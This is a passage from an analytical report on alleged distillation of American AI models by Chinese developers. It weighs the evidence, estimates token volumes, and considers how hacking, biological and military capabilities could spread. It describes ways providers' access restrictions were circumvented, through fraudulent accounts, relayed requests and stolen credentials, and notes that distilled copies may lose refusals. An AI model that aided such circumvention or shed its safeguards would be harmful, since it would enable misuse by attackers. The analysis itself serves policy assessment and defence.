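Catching up involves more of this kind of work than leading does. A follower knows which capability it wants and can measure its model against one that already has it, so AI may make up for a shortage of experienced staff sooner at a follower than at the frontier. None of these experiments tested that directly, and their results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are also becoming harder to measure.

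## Judging the real cases: Chinese laboratories and American models

Between early 2025 and September 2026, American AI companies and then the American government accused eight Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. The accusers have published detailed counts of what the developers took, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the developers' models gained. An assessor needs that measurement to judge how far a capability has spread.

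### The allegations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers, as Interconnects recounts. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

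Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

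On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu. They describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and list the American models that each company allegedly used. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

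The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It left out StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's counts, most of which are lower limits. Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime or for MiniMax's more recent activity.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
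|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
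| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The totals in the table also can't be used to rank the companies, because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's figure averages about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks in July, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months.

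According to Anthropic, the companies used Claude for more than collecting answers to imitate. Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning examples for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models and had Claude help build reinforcement-learning environments. Zhipu used Claude to grade outputs, filter training data and write new tasks. If Anthropic is right, a lab can also use a teacher model to help build the training tasks and environments that the model's answers don't contain.

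### The replies

Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it covered the June letter. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic named in its next disclosure. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but Anthropic also says distillation is legitimate in general. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use, which Tian's point does not address.

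In a memo of 23 April, the White House's science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distillation on an industrial scale. An academic centre at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. After American claims in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the product of intellectual property theft, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some also drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

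The accusers have interests too. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports export controls on chips. Its February post argued that Chinese progress is wrongly taken as a sign that those controls are ineffective, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. These interests don't make Anthropic's counts wrong, but they are a reason to treat the counts, which come from its own records, differently from its conclusions about the effect on Chinese models.

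### What each kind of evidence is worth

"They copied our model" can mean that a company collected the outputs, that it trained on them, that the training improved its model, or that it could not have built so good a model without them. Public evidence is strongest for collection and weakest for dependence. An assessor can weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true:

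odds after = odds before × Pr[evidence | claim true] / Pr[evidence | claim false]

Suppose 60% of models trained on Claude's outputs sometimes call themselves Claude, and 20% of other models do. Seeing a model call itself Claude then triples the odds that it was trained on Claude's outputs, so someone who thought this 50% likely should now think it 75% likely. The percentages are invented, but they show why evidence that sounds damning may justify only a modest change of mind.

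Query volume is good evidence of collection when the accuser can tie the accounts to a company. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these claims. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, describes the query counts as the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

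Even accurate counts of exchanges are higher than the number used as training data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they were their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, but it used most of them to clean text it had already collected.

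A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT has probably learned from text in which another model did so. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning teaches a student clusters of words that tend to appear together, which can include the teacher's name. He thinks the student is unlikely to pick up the name without the teacher's reasoning. But the text may not have come directly from the teacher's owner. It may have come from chatbot conversations that people posted online, or from an open-weight model that had itself been trained on Claude's answers.

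Because of the relayed requests, a customer who asks Kimi its name may get a reply from Claude, which would not be evidence about Kimi's training. Benchmark scores measured through the company's service could be affected in the same way. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading the model's weights, where the company has released them, and running the model on their own computers.

Similar outputs are also hard to interpret, since models released around the same time tend to behave alike, as Oderinwale found with coding agents. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared style or shared right answers. Suppose two unrelated models each get 10% of 1,000 questions wrong, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten. If their errors are independent, they should give the same wrong answer about once:

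1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

Finding thirty shared mistakes would look suspicious, but models' errors are not independent, because models learn from much of the same web text and find the same questions hard. The tester therefore needs to know how many mistakes are shared by pairs of models not suspected of copying. Even a clear excess would show only that the two models had a common source, which could be a public dataset. If the student had already called itself by the teacher's name, the excess wouldn't be separate confirmation, since the same few thousand examples could have caused both the name and the shared mistakes.

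Timing can rule out a claim of copying more easily than it can prove one, because a model can't be trained on the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet. It supports a claim best when the accuser sees the campaign as it happens. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That is hard to explain as ordinary use and is good evidence that MiniMax wanted Claude's newest abilities, but it doesn't show how many of them MiniMax's own model acquired.

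The best evidence would be the accused company's training records, and some companies may have revealed parts of theirs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic presumably saw some of that work, which would be more informative than any count of requests. Anthropic has not published the records behind its claim that Claude's reasoning helped train three generations of Qwen.

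### How much text the companies took

Converting exchanges into tokens lets us compare them with known training sets. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's fine-tuning set had 6.4 billion tokens. The table applies Lambert's assumption to some of Anthropic's exchange counts.

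| Company and disclosure | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot, February | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax, February | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| DeepSeek, September | 121 to 303 billion | 19 to 47 times |
| Alibaba, September | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 236 to 590 times |

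CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that the February total, even divided among the three companies, exceeds R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company about 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual division was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's set. Lambert expected that share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. His judgement may not apply to the far larger number of exchanges in July, though some of those were customers' requests.

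Alibaba's total, 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, is the most striking. It would equal between a tenth and a quarter of all the text in the first stage of training for the largest K2-Horizon model. The amount of new text is probably much smaller, because a coding agent normally resends the whole session so far with each request, repeating the same text across many exchanges. If each exchange added only 1,000 new tokens, Alibaba would still have had about 150 billion new tokens, more than twenty times R1's fine-tuning set.

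All the large campaigns therefore collected enough text for a full round of fine-tuning. Beyond that, the amount of text is a poor guide to how much a model gained. In the *s1* experiment, training on 1,000 well-chosen examples worked almost as well as training on 59,000, and Lambert notes that outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It doesn't give the size of the gains or name the models it tested, so outsiders can't compare its results with the published experiments.

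### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

The American agencies state that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported on K3 on 16 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that, in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Someone who saw only those results might well suspect that K3 had learned from Fable 5, the one model clearly ahead of it.

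Lambert thinks the dates make this unlikely. In his view, a teacher's answers mainly help near the start of a model's later training, and Fable 5 came too late for that. He also rejects the idea that Chinese laboratories used Fable to grade attempts during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much for a modest benefit.

His argument is strong against the claim that K3 was built on Fable, but weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable late in training. Fable was available before 12 June, when eWeek says access was restricted, which left Moonshot at least five weeks. Fine-tuning can be quick, and it can follow reinforcement learning, as it did for the largest K2-Horizon model. Moonshot could in principle have added a round of fine-tuning near the end, though it would also have needed time to collect, filter and test the data.

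Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a position between the two. In *On Kimi K3* he writes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3, "likely largely from Fable", but explains nothing close to all of it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and he isn't sure that its practical performance is much better than one would expect from a Kimi model of that size. A preliminary, unofficial estimate also puts its score on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities exactly on the existing Chinese trend. A large and unusual boost from Fable should have put K3 above that trend. But the trend may already include the effect of earlier distillation, so it doesn't show how K3 would have done without any.

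Anthropic's account is the strongest public evidence against the agencies' statement. Its September report covers activity up to August and describes only one attempt to distil Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. Most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to announce that Moonshot had copied its best public model, although it also had an interest in making Fable look well protected.

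The agencies may know something that Anthropic doesn't. CNAS points out that Anthropic may see little or nothing of what customers do when they use Claude through a cloud company, and intelligence agencies have their own sources. But on the public evidence, K3 is more likely to have learned from Opus than from Fable. Its high scores don't count against this, because a student that continues with reinforcement learning can surpass its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model, which was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well.

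### DeepSeek's teachers and their release dates

The agencies also name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3, its general model, and R1, which it built on V3. They date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. The table lists ten of them alongside DeepSeek's own releases.

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 2024) |
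| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3 update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 (experimental) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names of OpenAI products. They probably refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, though the first could be GPT-4o mini from 2024.

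Of the American models in question, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini existed when DeepSeek released the original R1. Later DeepSeek models could have learned from most of the others. The R1 update of 28 May could have learned from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews. V3.1 could have learned from Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and conceivably from Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out about two weeks earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same day as the experimental V3.2, so only the final V3.2 in December could plausibly have used it.

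This reading explains the list but not the dates, because three of the models came out after what would normally be called mid-2025. Most likely, the agencies combined evidence from a longer period under the names of two model families. The list for Moonshot is odd in similar ways, since it includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and GPT-3, which was five years old when the alleged campaign began.

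These problems don't clear DeepSeek, but they limit what the list can prove about R1, the model that made the company famous. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had taken hidden reasoning traces. The only reasoning model OpenAI sold before R1 was o1, in its preview and full versions, and o1 isn't on the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't produce hidden reasoning traces.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data from distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which predates the models released in 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have supplied enough of V3's training data to make the figure misleading, but the other models on the list came out too late to have supplied any.

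### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from its "sheer scale" and sophistication. CNAS, which also regards distillation as a serious threat, explains why that inference is difficult to test. A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts have neither the developer's base model nor its private data, and the distilled data is scattered across the records of several American companies. Even if analysts had all of this, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and CNAS cites a projection by Epoch AI that such runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. The answer might also go out of date quickly, because using a teacher to grade tasks that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a different effect from using it to grade tasks that take 10 million.

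CNAS nevertheless thinks the existing evidence is enough to justify action. It argues that skilled, well-funded companies in a very competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" to distill if it brought them no benefit. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. Like Kevin Xu, it suspects that distillation makes up for China's weak data industry.

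This is a good argument that distillation helps, but a much weaker one that it is central, because a company will use any method that is worth more than it costs. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little. Access may also have been cheap, since Anthropic alleges that the resellers behind much of it used stolen cards and credentials. Even large-scale use therefore doesn't show that the buyer would fail without it.

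"Core" should mean at least that the companies would fall well behind without American outputs, and several people who know the field doubt they would. Beren Millidge's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) calls frontier outputs a fantastic way to get a model's reasoning started, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects a cut-off to set some laboratories back temporarily. He thinks it would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

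Anthropic's figures don't fit Xu's distinction well, because by far the heaviest user was Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Alibaba may need the outputs more than Xu thinks, or it may have more staff and projects that can use them. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mainly copy.

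The companies have kept getting access to American models despite attempts to cut them off, so the cutoffs don't provide a natural experiment. When Anthropic banned one set of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another set. After failing with Fable, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. An assessor would need a long and nearly complete interruption, followed by a new model that fell short of expectations. Even then, a chip shortage could have caused the shortfall.

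### How far behind the Chinese models are

SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using Epoch AI's index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The figures up to November 2025 are approximate readings from a chart.

| Date | American lead in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

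The last gap amounts to roughly five months of American progress. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5, available by June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, American models would have reached K3's score of 158 around February 2026, five months before Moonshot released K3. The same calculation puts the November 2025 gap at about seven months. Both estimates assume steady progress and depend on the benchmarks. Lambert believes that Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a little closer to American ones than they are.

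The gap didn't closely track the alleged campaigns. The American lead tripled between January and November 2025, although the agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were all taking outputs from American models for at least part of that time. This doesn't show that distillation failed, because the lead might have grown even more without it. An assessor therefore can't use the size of the gap to estimate how much was copied.

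A follower can also stay close without using anyone's outputs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed many of the field's most important innovations, including reasoning models, and discusses how laboratories with less compute can keep up by replicating such work. A laboratory that starts when an innovation becomes public and needs a few months to repeat it will be a few months behind every time. It could have the same lag if it instead waited for each new American model and trained on its answers.

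Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but this pattern also fits both explanations. CNAS observes that distillation could produce it, because science and programming may be easier to extract from a teacher model. A company with limited compute would produce the same pattern if it chose to work on the skills its customers pay for.

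## Which dangerous capabilities could spread through outputs

Chinese developers mostly seem to want the skills their customers pay for, such as coding. Governments worry more about skills that could help someone break into computers or build weapons. These skills overlap, because a model that is good at repairing software is often good at attacking it too. A developer trying to copy a useful skill could therefore copy a dangerous one by accident.

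### Getting an answer and keeping the capability

Training a student model to copy a dangerous capability is useful to someone who wants to use that capability for months, make thousands of attempts with it, or keep it after the provider closes their account. Someone who wants one harmful answer needs only access to a model that will give it.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, once a model's weights become public, the developer can never again monitor the model's users or withdraw the model.

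A copy may also be cheaper to use, which matters to an attacker who expects to fail many times. AISI compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on security tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Few criminals could train a large model, but if a company distils a frontier model for ordinary commercial reasons and publishes the weights, criminals can download the result. The distilled model may never have learned the original's refusals, even if nobody tried to remove them. The White House science office also suspects deliberate removal. Its memo of April 2026 says that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

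Distillation adds danger only if the copy can do something harmful that existing open-weight models can't. An assessor therefore has to compare a suspected copy with both its teacher and the best existing open-weight model.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner would not allow, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it, which Epoch AI treats as separate skills. It concludes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations from April 2026, was a major advance in writing exploits.

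The answers to the four questions drawn from research on industrial technology transfer suggest that a student could learn both skills fairly well. An agent looking for a flaw reads the code, runs the program, looks at the result and tries again, so a record of its work shows most of its method. But providers try to block requests for attacks, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview presumably kept most copiers from getting any of its outputs.

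Success at writing exploits is easy to check. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 repaired flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. The test divides the work into 16 abilities and checks each one by computer, without a human or AI judge. A developer with a check like this can improve a model through practice, without a teacher model. Finding flaws is harder to score, because a program can confirm that a reported flaw is real but can't count the flaws the model missed.

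How much the skill depends on a larger system, the third question, differs between a single exploit and a whole attack. In the ExploitBench results that Cheng and colleagues report, Mythos Preview took full control of the targeted software in 21 of the 41 cases. Only one other model did so, in two cases, and it needed its developer's private supporting software. An attack on a company's network also requires a model to keep to a plan through many steps and setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the frontier models' remaining advantage more to this reliability than to basic security knowledge.

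AISI's results fit that view. On 70 short security tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether models get stuck for lack of security skill or for lack of planning.

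To copy this capability, an organisation mainly needs to already have a base model that codes well and enough compute to give it a great deal of practice. Few organisations have both, but several of those that do publish their models' weights, so these requirements limit who can make a copy much more than who can use one.

### Can a distilled model beat its teacher?

The White House memo says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. If so, frontier developers would always keep some advantage over anyone who copied them. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was.

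His counter-example is GLM 5.1, a Zhipu model that unnamed accusers say learned from Claude Opus 4.6. Lebovic's group had found vulnerabilities in real systems, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The group turned ten such cases into tests that a model passes only if it finds and exploits the flaw by itself. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, also beat Opus 4.6 on some of the tests, although small Qwen models of the previous generation could not complete them.

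The flaws were not public, so the models can't have memorised the answers, which makes the result more convincing than most benchmark scores. But ten tests are very few, and Opus 4.6 may have refused some steps it could have carried out. AISI later tested GLM 5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, on a larger set of tasks and found it roughly level with Opus 4.6, but only level with the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks. So GLM 5.1's advantage was probably limited to certain kinds of work.

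The memo and Lebovic could both be right, because a student might fall short of its teacher's full performance and still beat it at hacking. Lebovic says that his tests cover a small part of what a model can do, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 did better than GLM 5.1. But an attacker would care only about hacking ability, so the memo's statement is not a reliable reason to think that copies are harmless.

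His result is much weaker evidence that Zhipu copied its model's hacking skill from Opus. A student model that beats its teacher probably got part of its skill elsewhere, most likely from its own practice. The exchange count that Anthropic later published for Zhipu also covers June and July, months after GLM 5.1 came out, so it can't confirm that Opus was the teacher.

### Where Kimi K3 fell short

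In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. The table combines their results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) with figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
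| Simulated network attack, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 was the best open-weight model at the time, but it was far behind the leaders. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so the one success shows only that K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company once someone had given it a way in.

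The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on these tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks for a student model to be trained on. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that ordinary customers can barely access.

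If this is right, developers can sell a model's coding skill and keep others from copying its most dangerous skills just by not letting the model demonstrate them. But the explanation assumes that K3 got much of its ability from Claude, which public evidence doesn't establish. K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had given it less practice at long and difficult tasks, and Moonshot's next model makes this alternative seem more likely.

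### Hacking skill that comes with coding skill

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by training K3 further. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task, with "substantially larger post-training compute" than K3 had. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at writing exploits during this training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks the model practised on. It removed both from the training of the version whose weights it planned to publish, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

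Moonshot also trained a version without the removals, which allows a rare comparison. Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software and gives a model three attempts to write a working exploit for each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports these scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
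| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |

The full version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the released version gained 47.7, so 83% of the improvement survived the removals. This slightly overstates the case, because a model that already solves 90% of the tasks has little room to show that it is better. Comparing odds corrects for some of that. If a model solves a fraction *p* of the tasks, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.50 for K3, 4.26 for the released version and 9.53 for the full one. The share of the improvement that survived is then

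log(4.26 / 0.50) / log(9.53 / 0.50) ≈ 0.73

On either measure, the model gained most of its new hacking skill without the material that Moonshot removed. Maier concludes that the skill "came along with broad coding data" and that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. This fits the released version better than the full one, which had practised on security tasks. But even the released version started from K3, which already solved a third of the test and had probably learned about security from its own training data, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some material. The comparison therefore shows that general practice can make a model much better at hacking if it already knows something about security, but not that coding alone would teach a model to hack from scratch.

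Anthropic gives a similar account of Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and the model's security skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Both accounts come from developers describing their own products, but the developers are competitors with different training data, and the finding is awkward for companies that want to sell coding models.

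If hacking skill mostly follows from coding skill, blocking requests for attacks protects a frontier model less than The Decoder's explanation implies. A rival could train a student model on ordinary coding sessions, which providers sell to everyone, and the student might get better at writing exploits without ever seeing an attack. K3's weakness in July also looks less like a lasting result of missing examples, since Moonshot greatly improved the same model within about three months while removing security material from its training.

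Moonshot's scores come from its own test, but AISI has since examined the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's, which was released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. An open-weight model reached that level on these tests in about six months.

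Advanced hacking skill almost certainly reaches open-weight models within months. In July, AISI put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it says the gap has broadly held since. Copied coding outputs likely pass on some of this skill, though no experiment described here tested this directly. It is unknown how much of K3.1 Pro's skill came from another company's outputs. Moonshot's own large-scale training could account for most of the improvement since K3, and that training would have continued even if Moonshot had lost access to Claude.

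### Biological weapons

A working exploit works as soon as someone runs it, but someone with written instructions for a biological weapon still has to carry them out in a laboratory. Several researchers have argued that this practical work is a greater obstacle than getting the information. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller efforts, including that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She found that results depended heavily on skilled people and on an organisation that let them share what they learned. Aum had money, equipment and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Secrecy makes failure more likely, because a group in hiding can't easily ask other laboratories for help the way the laser builders did.

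Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises intelligence analysts for assuming that others can easily repeat a published experiment. She examined some of the experiments that had alarmed them and found that success had depended on practical skills the papers didn't convey. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), agree that such skill is a barrier but warn against treating the barrier as permanent. Standard methods and better equipment can reduce the skill a task requires, as happened with PCR machines.

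All of this research predates capable language models, which might reduce it further. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models are improving rapidly in every field AISI tests. In chemistry and biology, AISI found that they now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting failed laboratory work. Troubleshooting matters most here because a beginner whose experiment fails has usually needed an experienced colleague to explain what went wrong. A model can now give some of that advice to someone who has no such colleague.

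Good advice doesn't give a beginner steady hands or a trained eye, though. The beginner still has to notice the important detail, describe it to the model correctly and carry out the correction. Comparing a model's answers with an expert's doesn't show how well a beginner would do with the model's help, but it does suggest that arguments from the history of weapons programmes are less reassuring than they were ten years ago.

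Judging by the four questions, this expertise looks harder for a student model to acquire than hacking skills. The teacher's written advice explains what to do but conveys little of how it feels to do it. A copier can't easily check whether the advice works, since that would take a laboratory, skilled staff and a long time. Using the advice also takes people and equipment that no model supplies. The student would need to be built on a large base model to hold the many obscure facts involved.

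Such a copy would still be useful to someone with bad intentions. A weapons project would need advice over months or years, and each conversation with a closed model would give the provider another chance to notice. A private copy removes that risk. Even if the closed model refuses dangerous questions, a student model may still acquire some of the expertise. Students learn general scientific reasoning well from harmless examples, and a good open-weight base model already contains a great deal of published biology. K3.1 Pro's hacking skill is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can't practise laboratory work by running a program.

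The evidence therefore supports fairly high confidence that a model will not acquire hands-on skill from another model's text. It supports much less confidence that written expertise and troubleshooting ability will not transfer this way. A student model might learn enough of these to help a trained biologist well before it could guide a beginner.

### Military use

Armed forces have already distilled American models, though the documented examples are modest. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, reviews dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. In the clearest case, members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit, possibly part of its Rocket Force, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train several smaller models to summarise computer code. They compared summaries from two models and reported "no significant differences"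 in accuracy, completeness or concision.

By that measure, the unit copied the skill almost completely. But the skill is narrow, the teacher model was old, and summarising code is as useful to a bank as to an army. The military advantage comes from having a small model that can run on the army's own computers without a network connection.

Other cases involve policing. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, improved a model by training it on corrected answers from an OpenAI model. A group at the North University of China, which grew out of the arms industry, distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media. Engineers at a state-owned electronics company distilled models to run on the processors inside street cameras and identify faces in crowds. Most of the public security research that Cheung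 found, however, seems to use Chinese teacher models.

These papers mainly describe experiments and proposals, so they are poor evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have put into service. They also appear a year or two after the work they describe, and they leave out secret projects. Cheung reasonably treats them as a minimum estimate of what the researchers can do. He calls the role of distillation in Chinese AI "not decisive", but still a problem.

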